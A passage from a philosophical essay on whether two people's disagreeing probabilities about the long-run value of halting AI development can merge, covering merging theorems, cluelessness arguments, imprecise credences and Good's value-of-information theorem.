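Now suppose Ana is certain from the start that the coin is fair, so that d is 0, and she is right. Like the person who knew that a coin's chance of heads was 0.6, she never gets Ben to agree about the exact long-run share of heads, but they soon have no reason to bet against each other on any particular toss. This is weak merging, which Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied in *Weak and strong merging of opinions* because of its use in game theory.

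The ratio of the probabilities Ana and Ben gave to the observed tosses shows how weak merging can occur without merging. In the earlier bent-coin case, where both spread their probability smoothly, that ratio levelled off at about 11.4. Here, if exactly half the tosses land heads, the ratio is about 8 after 100 tosses, 25 after 1,000 and 798 after a million. It never levels off, so Ana and Ben don't merge. But each further toss multiplies it by a factor closer to 1, and Kalai and Lehrer proved that this is enough for weak merging.

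Weak merging is much easier to obtain. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a person with Ben's even spread will merge weakly with someone who knows the coin's chance of heads, whatever that chance is, but no single prior can merge in the full sense with all such people. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, found that one prior can merge weakly with every process in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of previous ones. But no prior merges weakly with every process, because an opponent could look at Ben's forecast before each observation and then produce whichever result Ben thought less likely. Ben would be wrong for ever, even though the sequence would be perfectly regular to anyone who knew the opponent's rule.

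Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* defines an even weaker condition, almost weak merging, in which two people's forecasts of the near future become close except at a vanishing share of times. The paper gives many cases where this holds without absolute continuity. Suppose Ana is certain that a light will always stay green, and Ben agrees except on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when he gives green a probability of one half. In the first million days they disagree on just 20, and so they merge almost weakly. Whether this is good enough depends on what happens on those 20 days. If a government made its few big decisions about AI on exactly those days, Ana and Ben would disagree at every one of them.

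Noguchi explains that economists turned to weak merging because players who discount future payoffs have no use for information about the infinite future. Ana and Ben do have a use for it, because S is about the far future. Two people can agree closely about the near future and still disagree about the far future. Suppose a coin has landed heads a million times in a row. With his even spread, Ben now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.999999, but he gives only about one half to the next million tosses all landing heads, and zero to the coin landing heads for ever. Somebody who thought from the start that the coin might have two heads would also expect heads on the next toss, but would be almost certain that the coin will land heads for ever.

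### Certain by one's own lights

Another objection is that even if Ana and Ben share null sets, the theorem shows only that each is certain they will merge, not that they will. The philosopher Clark Glymour made this point in 1980 about the theorem on convergence to the truth. He wrote that it doesn't establish that a rational Bayesian will reach the truth; "it only tells us that rational Bayesians are certain that he will". Earman compared the phrase "almost surely" to a rug under which people sweep unpleasant facts. Nielsen and Stewart, who quote both, point out that if the actual world is among the possibilities to which Ana gives probability zero, the theorem allows her and Ben to disagree forever.

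In 2013 Gordon Belot made this an objection to Bayesianism itself. He argued that people should be able to admit that their method of inquiry might fail. A Bayesian with complete evidence has to give that possibility probability zero, so Belot concluded that the convergence theorems rule out a reasonable modesty.

Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the charge does not apply to Bayesians who deny that rationality requires countable additivity, because without it they can doubt that they will reach the truth. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied that Belot's standard is self-defeating because it itself requires extreme opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. They proposed judging modesty by whether rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve disputes. Nielsen and Stewart ask which priors that proposal covers, how much evidence it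 needs, and whether the disputes end surely or only almost surely.

*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) describes the exceptions more precisely by studying individual sequences of data. It shows that a suitably strong form of weak merging can characterize two standard definitions of a random sequence. If the data are random by the standards of Ana's prior, her forecasts of the next observation will come together with those of any computable rival who is compatible with her in a certain sense. This guarantee is more informative because the exceptions are no longer just an unspecified set with probability zero. But no finite amount of data can show Ana that the whole sequence is random by her standards, so she still has to assume that it is.

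### Discrediting a forecaster

Vladimir Vovk avoids relying on anybody's confidence by having an outsider, called Sceptic, bet play money against both forecasters at the odds they announce. A forecaster loses credibility if Sceptic gets very rich against them without ever risking debt, because good odds should not allow that.

Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other always gives it 0.6. Sceptic starts with one unit of money to bet against each. Sceptic can bet so that heads multiplies the sum held against the first forecaster by 1.101 and the sum held against the second by 0.918, while tails multiplies them by 0.899 and 1.124. Each bet is fair at the odds of the forecaster who accepts it. Whichever way the coin lands, the product of the two sums grows by about 1%. After 1,000 tosses the product exceeds 25,000, so at least one of the sums must exceed 160.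 This result requires no assumption about the coin, and neither forecaster has to regard the other's opinions as possible.

Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, derived exact relations of this kind for forecasts of the next observation. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, extended the idea to forecasts of the whole infinite future. Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the total variation distance between the forecasts goes to zero or Sceptic's money from betting against at least one of the forecasters grows without limit. This result does not assume absolute continuity, and it concerns what happens in the betting rather than what either forecaster believes beforehand. It seems to me the best answer yet to Glymour's objection.

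The answer is limited because the 2024 result sets no date by which Sceptic will be rich or the forecasts close together. Vovk regards a version with definite numbers as a problem for future research. The result also depends on the bets paying out. Vovk considers evidence that never becomes certain, and notes that if two forecasters in that setting never change their forecasts, Sceptic wins nothing from either of them, however far apart the forecasts are. Ana and Ben could be in much the same position over S. If nothing ever settles whether the halt made the far future better, and each keeps their original number, nobody can discredit either of them.

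### Probabilities that never reach a date

Blackwell and Dubins also assumed countable additivity, which Savage's axioms for rational preference do not require. Many subjective Bayesians start from those axioms. *Merging and Testing Opinions* contains an example in which Savage's axioms and absolute continuity both hold but two people's opinions never merge.

In a version of that example, Ana and Ben watch a lamp that is dark on day k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so dark days soon become very rare. Ana is certain that this pattern will continue forever. Ben gives this probability one half and gives the other half to the lamp burning out for good one day, but he gives probability zero to its burning out on any particular day. Ben's opinion is coherent without countable additivity, which would forbid it because an endless list of zeros adds up to zero, not one half.

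Whatever date he has reached, he is now certain that any burnout will come later, so both of his hypotheses give the record so far the same probability. His probability that the lamp will burn out therefore stays at one half for ever, and Ana's stays at zero. People sometimes talk about AI in a similar way, when they say that a disaster is bound to happen eventually but won't give any probability to its happening by any particular year. Evidence can't bear on that opinion until they attach some probability to dates.

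Giving up countable additivity doesn't always prevent merging, since some opinions that violate it still merge with every compatible opinion. But *Merging and Testing Opinions* shows that allowing every such violation makes it harder to expose experts who know nothing. If experts may announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, an ignorant one can choose opinions at random in a way that will probably pass any test an honest, informed expert would probably pass. A tester can design a test that exposes the ignorant if experts may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible one. Elga's reply to Belot, which makes room for modesty, therefore has this drawback.

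### What Ana and Ben may have ruled out

A large disagreement between Ana and Ben over S does not itself prevent their opinions from merging, since even probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are compatible with shared null sets. Merging can fail when one of them considers a whole model of the future that the other excludes.

Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.3 to a future in which whoever controls the most powerful AI systems keeps control forever. Ben gives some probability to a regime lasting a thousand years, or a million, but none to one lasting forever. If the rest of Ana's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, then d is 0.7. She should then give a probability of 0.3 to their opinions ending up as far apart as possible, even with complete evidence. As one regime survived century after century, she would grow surer that it was permanent while he remained certain that it would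 eventually fall, just as with the coin that keeps landing heads.

They might still agree about S, because both could conclude that the halt was good whether or not control lasts forever. But whether control is permanent matters a great deal to the halt's value, because nobody could correct a mistake made by a regime that never ends. A disagreement about permanence could easily become a disagreement about S.

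A different problem arises if neither of them has thought of the right model. Their null sets may then match, and they may merge on a description of the future that leaves out what will happen, as the two people with the bent coin did. This kind of unawareness is also one of the grounds for cluelessness.

### Hypotheses that arrive late

In practice, Ana can describe her model of permanent control to Ben, and he can decide to give it some probability. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this because it never raises a probability from zero, but scientists do it when somebody proposes a theory nobody had considered.

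Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a formal account of such changes in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016). On their account, an open-minded Bayesian reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis is added, the Bayesian gives it part of this reserve, then works out how probable it would be now if it had been on the list from the beginning.

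Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide later showed, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, that this procedure loses the classical guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis. Giving new hypotheses credit for old evidence can prevent convergence. Suppose Ana has watched 20 tosses of a fair coin, and somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and will land heads next. This hypothesis gives the past tosses a probability of 1, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives them about one in a million. If Ana gives the new hypothesis a prior probability of one in a thousand and then credits it with the past tosses, it becomes about a thousand times as probable as fairness, and she becomes almost certain of heads. If the coin lands tails, somebody can propose another hypothesis that fits all 21 tosses. If this keeps happening, her forecasts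 may never settle, even though she considered fairness from the start.

Sterkenburg and de Heide recovered a version of the guarantee with a forward-looking rule, under which a new hypothesis gets credit only for what it predicts after it joins the list. In the same example, Ana's probability of heads would move only from 0.5 to 0.5005. But a good theory then gets no credit for explaining what people already knew, although scientists often count such explanations strongly in a theory's favor.

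For Ana and Ben, such a rule would help only if both added the same hypotheses. If Ana adopts a new model of the far future and Ben gives it zero probability, they may no longer share the same null sets. The improved guarantee also begins only once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, and for a question about the far future, that might not happen before governments have to decide on the halt.

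## The case that no available inquiry settles the sign

Adding hypotheses as they occur to people works well enough if the list is nearly complete or the missing hypotheses matter little. Some philosophers think that neither condition holds for the far future. They accept the merging theorems but doubt that Ana and Ben could gather anything like complete evidence about S. They also think that neither 0.7 nor 0.35 was justified, and that a compromise of 0.5 wouldn't be either.

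### Effects that never die out

The worry goes back to a 2000 paper by the philosopher James Lenman. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) traces it to the demand that anyone who judges actions by their consequences count all of them, however remote. A story told by a priest named Max Tremmel shows how much remote consequences can matter. Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, said he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

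Less dramatic actions have large effects too. Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point on their journeys at a different time, and so delay or hurry other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference is enough to change which child they conceive, and everything that child does is then a consequence of stopping to help.

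Such effects generally don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the running total is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, that distance averages about 80 units, which would outweigh a benefit of one unit to the old lady. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better in the end.

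Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because a sensible person chooses by expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb leads to one. These possibilities cancel in the average, even though the actual effects won't, so the benefit to the old lady makes helping her the better choice.

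This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because the probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour might give red a probability of 1/2, by considering red and not red, or 1/10, by listing ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails, but argues that some narrower version must be right because otherwise nobody could draw conclusions from a medical trial.

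### Reasons without a mirror image

The principle of indifference doesn't apply to the halt, because there are specific reasons on each side. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think the reverse, and no clear way to weigh them. The halt could allow a year of safety research, which is a reason for it, but a careless developer could carry out a secret training run, which is a reason against it. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so no plausible principle implies that they balance.

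Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population for generations. Some of the studies that Mogensen reviews find that parents respond by having fewer children, enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller response. Even if researchers settled that, people would still disagree about whether a larger population is good. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes, in which case even helping the old lady may be in doubt.

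### A range instead of a number

One response is that Ana should settle on a number and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but explores an alternative called imprecise credences, in which a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs.

A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 illustrates the motivation for using a range of probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. A range fits both, and it also distinguishes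 a known proportion from an unknown one.

The bystander who rejected both Ana's and Ben's numbers might have a range from 0.2 to 0.8 for S. To turn this range into a decision, Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which a person prefers one act to another only if every probability function in the set gives it the higher expected value. Suppose that a good halt would gain as much as a bad one would lose. The halt then has the higher expected value under the functions that put S above 0.5 and the lower under those that put it below 0.5, so the bystander has no preference. A small extra benefit, such as slightly lower electricity bills during the halt, would not give the bystander a preference, though it would be enough to decide the matter for someone who thought the two options exactly equal.

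Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. One spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child, and the other saves a young child's life with bednets for about $4,500. The nets seem obviously better if the very long run is ignored. But Nick Bostrom has estimated that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, and either donation might slightly raise or lower that risk. If even one function in a donor's set gives the wish the higher expected value, the donor has no impartial reason to prefer the nets. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove the set must include such a function, and that the argument rests largely on intuition.

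Adam Elga pointed out another flaw in the maximality rule in 2010. Suppose the bystander has the same probability range, 0.2 to 0.8, for a claim that somebody will check tomorrow, and hears of two bets. One wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But the first bet loses $5 on average at a probability of 0.8, and the second loses the same at 0.2, so the rule allows the bystander to refuse each in turn and miss the guaranteed $5. Mogensen replies only that the rival rules have equally bad faults.

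### The argument from unawareness

The considerations so far are ones somebody has thought of. DiGiovanni adds unawareness, which means failing to conceive of some possibilities, or conceiving of them too coarsely to evaluate them. "Humans keep control of AI" covers a huge range of futures, some wonderful and some terrible, and nobody can list them all, let alone average their values. DiGiovanni's June 2026 restatement of the argument has three premises.

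To prefer the halt on impartial grounds is to prefer it because of its consequences for everyone affected, at any time and place. According to the normative premise, a rule of thumb in favor of caution isn't enough to justify Ana in this preference. She needs grounds to expect that an idealized version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the halt the higher expected value.

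According to the conceptual premise, if Ana's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting her idealized self to rank the halt above, below or equal to the alternative. Any precise number would be arbitrary, and so would an overall best guess without numbers.

The empirical premise is that, for any two actions, everybody's understanding of the consequences is that coarse. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

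Even if this conclusion is right, DiGiovanni holds that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people. Ana could support the halt because she had promised to, but not because it would make the far future better. Critics object that governments must either order the halt or not, so the options have to be comparable. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give them a reason to choose either option. He is less sure of other parts of the argument, and says that the normative premise and the rejection of best guesses most need criticism.

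### An AI intervention whose sign flips

To support the empirical premise, DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, models the effect of working on AI control, which is research into keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. In the model, the future can lock into one of four paths. In the first three, a civilization from Earth spreads through space with the values of rogue AIs, relatively benevolent humans, or relatively malevolent humans. The fourth, "other", covers everything else, including possibilities nobody has thought of. Working on AI control changes the probability of each path, and its total effect is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that path.

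DiGiovanni gives ranges instead of single figures. The work might lower the probability of the rogue path by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 if, for example, AI companies grew complacent. The rogue path is worth between 0 and 1, the benevolent one between 0.2 and 2, the malevolent one between −0.5 and 0.1, and "other" between −0.2 and 1.5.

Suppose the work lowers the probability of the rogue path by 2 points, and 1 of those points goes to the benevolent path, 0.9 to "other" and 0.1 to the malevolent path. Let their values be 0.7 for rogue, 0 for "other" and −0.2 for malevolent. If the benevolent path is worth 2, the total effect is

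−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = +0.0058

If the benevolent path is worth 0.2, the same sum gives −0.0122. The sign changes when that path is worth 1.42, well inside the range. So the work can do harm even when the benevolent path is better than the rogue one, because only half the probability it takes from the rogue path goes to the benevolent path.

| What differs | Setting | Total effect |
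|---|---|---|
| Value of the benevolent path | 2.0 | +0.0058 |
| | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the probability of the rogue path, offset in "other" | −0.5 points | +0.0005 |
| | +0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from the rogue path go | all to benevolent | +0.0010 |
| | 0.04 to benevolent, 0.16 to "other" | −0.0003 |

In the top pair of rows, the doubt is whether the intended outcome is good. In the other two pairs, it is whether the work would achieve that outcome and what else it would change. DiGiovanni argues that an intervention has to be robust in both respects. The halt raises the same doubts, since a year's delay might not make AI safer and might change which country or company leads afterwards.

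Taking the middle of every range gives a total of about +0.0019, but changing only the value of "other" to −0.2 makes the total −0.00025. DiGiovanni rejects averaging because any choice of weights would be as arbitrary as a single number, and acknowledges that the ranges are themselves invented. The model therefore shows that ranges this wide don't settle whether AI control work does more good than harm, not that the work is as likely to harm as to help. Anyone who can defend narrower ranges can avoid this result, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think they can. In 2021 they wrote that no reasonable set would include even one probability function on which work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they understate how badly such work could backfire.

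### Discoveries that reversed earlier verdicts

Part of the case for wide ranges is historical. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without suspecting how much science would matter. More recently, early warnings that advanced AI could be catastrophic seemed useful, but they may have helped inspire people to found the companies now racing to build it. Campaigners who persuade people that farm animals are intelligent may lead them to eat a larger number of smaller animals. DiGiovanni infers from these cases that there are probably more such reversals we haven't discovered yet.

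Even a few undiscovered considerations could make today's verdict on the halt almost uninformative about the final one. Suppose five remain, and each independently has a 30% chance of reversing the verdict. Today's verdict will match the final one only if the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of (1 + 0.4⁵)/2, or about 50.5%. Someone willing to assign precise probabilities would still act on that half-point advantage. But if each consideration had a 60% chance of reversing the verdict, the figure would be just under 50%, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

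The historical evidence is suggestive but weak. People remember these cases because the verdict changed, and a fair count would include cases where further thought did not change it. People also found each reversal through inquiry, which is some reason to expect further inquiry to uncover others, but inquiry has never shown that the latest reversal was the last.

### What merging means for a range

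If opinions come in ranges, merging has to be defined for a whole set of probability functions, not just two. A set merges when the largest total variation distance between any two of its members goes to zero. Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 1990 that this can be harder to achieve than merging between each pair.

Suppose someone watching a bent coin holds every prior of the form Beta(2m, 8m), where m is any positive whole number. These priors all give heads an initial probability of 0.2 and share null sets, so any two will merge. Ben's prior from the earlier coin example has m = 1, and the stubborn third person's has m = 1,000. After any number of tosses, members with large enough m still give heads a probability as close to 0.2 as anyone likes. The tosses therefore turn a precise opinion into a wide range of probabilities, which further tosses never narrow to a single value.

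Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that consensus does occur when the set of opinions is suitably compact. Roughly, this means the opinions in the set can't get ever closer to a limit outside it, as they do here with certainty that the chance is exactly 0.2. Sets built from a finite list of opinions, as described earlier, meet the condition.

People who believe in deep cluelessness can deny that the bystander's set is so simple. The set is meant to include every reasonable way of filling in a coarse description of the future, and it isn't obvious that any finite list covers them all. They can also deny that the evidence is complete enough to settle S.

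### When evidence widens the range

Even a set of two probability functions can spread out before it narrows. Suppose a developer has hidden a training run in one of two countries, and inspectors toss a fair coin, searching the first country if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails. Let G be the claim that the run is in the first country. One function in the bystander's set gives G a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. The coin toss is independent of G under both functions.

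The inspectors choose the right country if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if neither happens. Before the toss, both functions give this a probability of one half:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

If the coin lands heads, the inspectors are right only if G is true, and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they are right only if G is false, and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. Either way, the bystander begins with a precise 0.5 and ends with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which philosophers call dilation.

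This can make information unwelcome. Suppose a $40 ticket pays $100 if the inspectors choose correctly. Before the toss, its expected gain is $10 on both functions. Afterwards, the expected gain is −$30 on one and +$50 on the other, whichever way the coin lands. A cautious person who judges each act by its lowest expected value will then refuse the ticket, so they would pay up to $10 extra to buy it without hearing the result. Mogensen notes that the maximality rule permits people to avoid free information in cases like this, but doesn't require it. Someone with only one of the two functions would want to hear the result, buy only if it was favorable, and gain $25 on average.

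Dilation therefore shows that research does not always reduce imprecision. For example, a study might show which developer would take the lead after a halt, yet leave the bystander less sure what to think if nobody knows whether that developer is trustworthy. But the coin example needs a special structure, in which a coin with a precise probability masks a claim with an imprecise one until somebody sees how the coin landed. Evidence about G itself can narrow the range. If satellite images are 81 times more probable when G is true than when it is false, they raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 and a probability of 0.9 to about 0.999, so the width of the range shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.1. A search of both countries would reduce it to zero. All of this is consistent with Schervish and Seidenfeld's result, which is about where opinions end up, not about each step on the way.

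A separate difficulty remains even when research goes well. Suppose it produces the version of the halt that lapses as soon as any developer breaks it. Suppose also that, compared with doing nothing, this version scores +1 on both functions in a set, while the original halt scores +10 on one and −5 on the other. Under the maximality rule, the new version is better than doing nothing but not better than the original, even though the original is not better than doing nothing. DiGiovanni uses this feature of the rule to argue that even thinking more may lack an impartial justification, since it might lead only to options of this kind.

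The claim is about current inquiry. When asked in the summer of 2026 whether people must always remain clueless, DiGiovanni replied that they might be able to compare some actions if they had far more evidence and better models of the cosmos, but that acquiring these seems very hard.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

The most direct objection to the argument extends Greaves's treatment of the old lady. If Ana has no idea whether the effects she hasn't thought of are good or bad, perhaps they cancel in expectation and she can decide based on the ones she knows.

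DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the net direction of these effects is different from knowing that they balance. When Ana discovers a new way for the halt to backfire, that should change her view of the possibilities still undiscovered, so she can no longer treat them as symmetric. One reader, Robi Rahman, answers that if a discovery carries information about the missing effects, Ana should update on it and act. DiGiovanni responds that such information points in several directions, so the overall update is unclear. A new backfire risk might mean that more remain undiscovered, but it might also mean that people in Ana's circle are especially good at thinking of risks and have overlooked benefits.

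The point about discoveries is weaker than it looks. A person who knows nothing about a bent coin can reasonably give heads a probability of 0.5, although the first toss will move that number to 2/3 or 1/3. The prospect of an update doesn't make the present number wrong, because it is already the average of the later ones. The reply depends on the claim that Ana already has conflicting evidence about the missing effects and no principled way to weigh it. People who think that rationality requires a single number will say that she should weigh it as well as she can, so the disagreement comes back to whether a best guess is better than none.

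### Whether the argument proves too much

People also overlook possibilities when they take an aspirin or choose a school, and nobody concludes that such choices are baseless. Richard Ngo has objected that if coarse understanding and unknown possibilities don't make people clueless about these choices, it is unclear why they should make people clueless about the impartial good. DiGiovanni answers that people become clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. No reasonable way of filling in the details reverses the judgment that aspirin is worth taking for a headache. Somebody with a headache understands roughly how aspirin works and has seen it work many times, whereas nobody has seen a civilization spread through space.

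The answer justifies taking aspirin only as a cure for headaches. Taking it also changes who meets whom and which children people conceive, so as a contribution to the total good it is no better justified than anything else. DiGiovanni accepts this. *The Train to Arbitraryland* raises a related difficulty, that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess, and rejects the most radical version of the view based on some contrived cases. Some questions may still fall past that point even if we can't locate it exactly, and the halt's effect on the far future is a good candidate. But Ana and Ben also disagree about nearer matters, such as whether a halt would make a serious AI accident less likely within ten years, and those may be much more like the question of whether aspirin cures a headache.

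Richard Chappell, who defends fallibilism as an alternative, and Mogensen himself have suggested that some acts are obviously better for the world than others, so one of the premises must be false even if nobody can say which. DiGiovanni replies that people have to weigh the total consequences of each act and can't simply perceive which are better, so an intuition about the result is only as trustworthy as the weighing behind it. This reply is persuasive about the halt, on which Ana's and Ben's intuitions already conflict. It is harder to accept about saving a child from malaria, where almost everyone has the same intuition and would reject a philosophical premise before abandoning it.

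## The case that inquiry is worth pursuing without a promise of agreement

Ana and Ben might both benefit from a study of the halt even if they disagree about S forever. A study can improve a decision by moving someone's probability far enough to change their choice, even if that probability never gets near 0 or 1. This argument for inquiry doesn't require shared null sets or complete evidence.

### Good's theorem

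The statistician I. J. Good published the central result in a three-page note in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked ten years earlier. Someone betting on a horse could work out its chances from the jockey's identity alone, or from everything known about the race. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why is the second a better guide? Frank Ramsey had sketched an answer in the 1920s without publishing it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931.

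Good proved that a person who has precise probabilities and maximizes expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose a good halt gains 10 units of value compared with not halting, and a bad one loses 10. Ana expects the halt to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so she recommends it, while Ben expects it to lose 3 and recommends against it. Now suppose they can consult a free study that gives the right verdict on S 80% of the time, whether S is true or false.

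| | Study favorable | Study unfavorable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, halt | +5.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 |
| Ana, no halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, halt | +1.5 | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| Ben, no halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the amount the act contributes to expected value in the cases where the study gives that result. Ana's probability that S is true and the study is favorable is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and her probability that S is false and the study is favorable is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Her first entry is therefore (0.56 − 0.06) × 10 = 5.

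Without the study, Ana must choose a whole row, and the best she can get is 4. With it, she can choose the better entry in each column, which gives her 5 + 0 = 5. Ben goes from 0 to 1.5 in the same way. The same reasoning proves the general case, because the best entries from every column can never add up to less than the best single row.

A favorable result would raise Ana's probability to 0.90 and Ben's to 0.68, and both would support the halt. An unfavorable result would lower them to 0.37 and 0.12, and both would oppose it. Either result would make them agree about what to do, even though their probabilities would still differ by more than 0.2.

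The gain is only an average. Ana thinks there is a 14% chance that the study will lead her to reject a halt that would have helped, and a 24% chance that it will lead her to reject one that would have done harm. If the study were right only two-thirds of the time, it would be worth nothing to her, because even an unfavorable result would leave her at 0.54, still in favor of the halt. The same study would be worth about 0.17 to Ben, because a favorable result would be just enough to persuade him.

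### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out the proof's assumptions, one of which is that gathering the evidence doesn't change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. A published study of how inspectors detect secret training runs could also change the situation if it taught a careless developer how to evade the inspectors. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can do harm through other people's reactions to it.

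Ana must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He would be right to avoid the experiment. The theorem also assumes that the evidence is free. If the 80% study has a price, Ana should pay at most 1 unit for it and Ben at most 1.5. The theorem can also fail for people whose probabilities are not countably additive, and for those who judge an act partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world.

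The result doesn't require Ana to become certain of what she observes. Skyrms shows that it holds for any change of opinion that she regards in advance as learning, which means, for example, that her current probability for S, given that she will end up at 0.6, is 0.6. Even a period of quiet thought can qualify. So "fluid" evidence, such as the blurred photograph that can prevent two people's opinions from merging, may still be worth having for each of them individually.

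Like the merging theorems, Good's theorem gives a guarantee that is relative to a person's own probabilities. The gain of 1 unit depends on Ana's probability of 0.7 and on her belief that the study is right 80% of the time. Hosiasson gave an argument that extends to actual winnings. Torsell explains that, in a series of bets, people whose probabilities match the actual frequencies win at least as much with more evidence as with less. But nobody has frequencies for the far-future effects of halting AI development.

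Precise probabilities are the assumption that matters most here. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to imprecise credences under the plausible decision rules, and favors rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. In the hidden training run, where the coin toss caused dilation, hearing how the coin had landed could lead a cautious person to turn down a good bet.

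*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that information can't lower the guaranteed value of a cautious person's decision if they are free to ignore it. Before the coin toss, this person could plan to take the bet whatever the result. Hearing the result would then do no harm, provided they kept to the plan. The value of research for people with imprecise probabilities therefore depends partly on whether they can stick to a plan.

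London and Mohseni prove a related result, that refining a coarsely understood option has positive expected value under broad conditions. Suppose Ana values the halt at 4, then realizes that governments could design it in two ways she had not distinguished. If she expects one design to be worth 7 and the other 1, and thinks the two are equally likely, the average is still 4. But once she knows which is which, she can argue for the one worth 7. One of the conditions for the result is that a person's present valuation equals the average of the valuations they expect to reach. DiGiovanni would not grant this for the far future, since he thinks Ana's 4 was already arbitrary.

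### Credences that further evidence would move

Research on the far future is expensive, so people also need to know which questions to study. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, thinks this is the real problem in complex cluelessness. Lewis would let Ana keep a precise credence of 0.7 and ask how much it would change with more evidence or thought. Lewis calls a credence fragile if it would change a lot and resilient if it would hardly change.

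Two people can assign the same probability to a claim and differ greatly in how far they should expect further study to move them. If the best study anyone could carry out is right 80% of the time, Ana should expect it to move her probability of 0.7 up or down by about 0.25 on average. If it is right only 52% of the time, she should expect a movement of about 0.02.

Lewis considers simple cluelessness resilient to further inquiry and complex cluelessness fragile. Someone could think for a thousand years about helping an old lady across the road without learning whether the resulting delays would lead to better or worse people being born. Nobody can work out how to wave their arms so as to prevent hurricanes, but engineers can predict that a plane will fly without tracking every molecule of air, and some influences on the long run may be similarly predictable. Lewis's example of complex cluelessness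 is whether economic growth in poor countries makes the far future better. An hour's study, or a decade's, might well change Lewis's best guess, though it would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Lewis thinks it is a mistake to settle such a question in a few minutes and then spend years refining estimates of smaller effects.

This leads to a different response to cluelessness. DiGiovanni takes a verdict that could easily flip as a reason to suspend judgment about the halt, while Lewis takes it as a reason to study the halt before almost anything else. But Lewis allows that a question might turn out to have an endless series of considerations, each reversing the last, and would treat such a question with indifference, as in the old lady's case.

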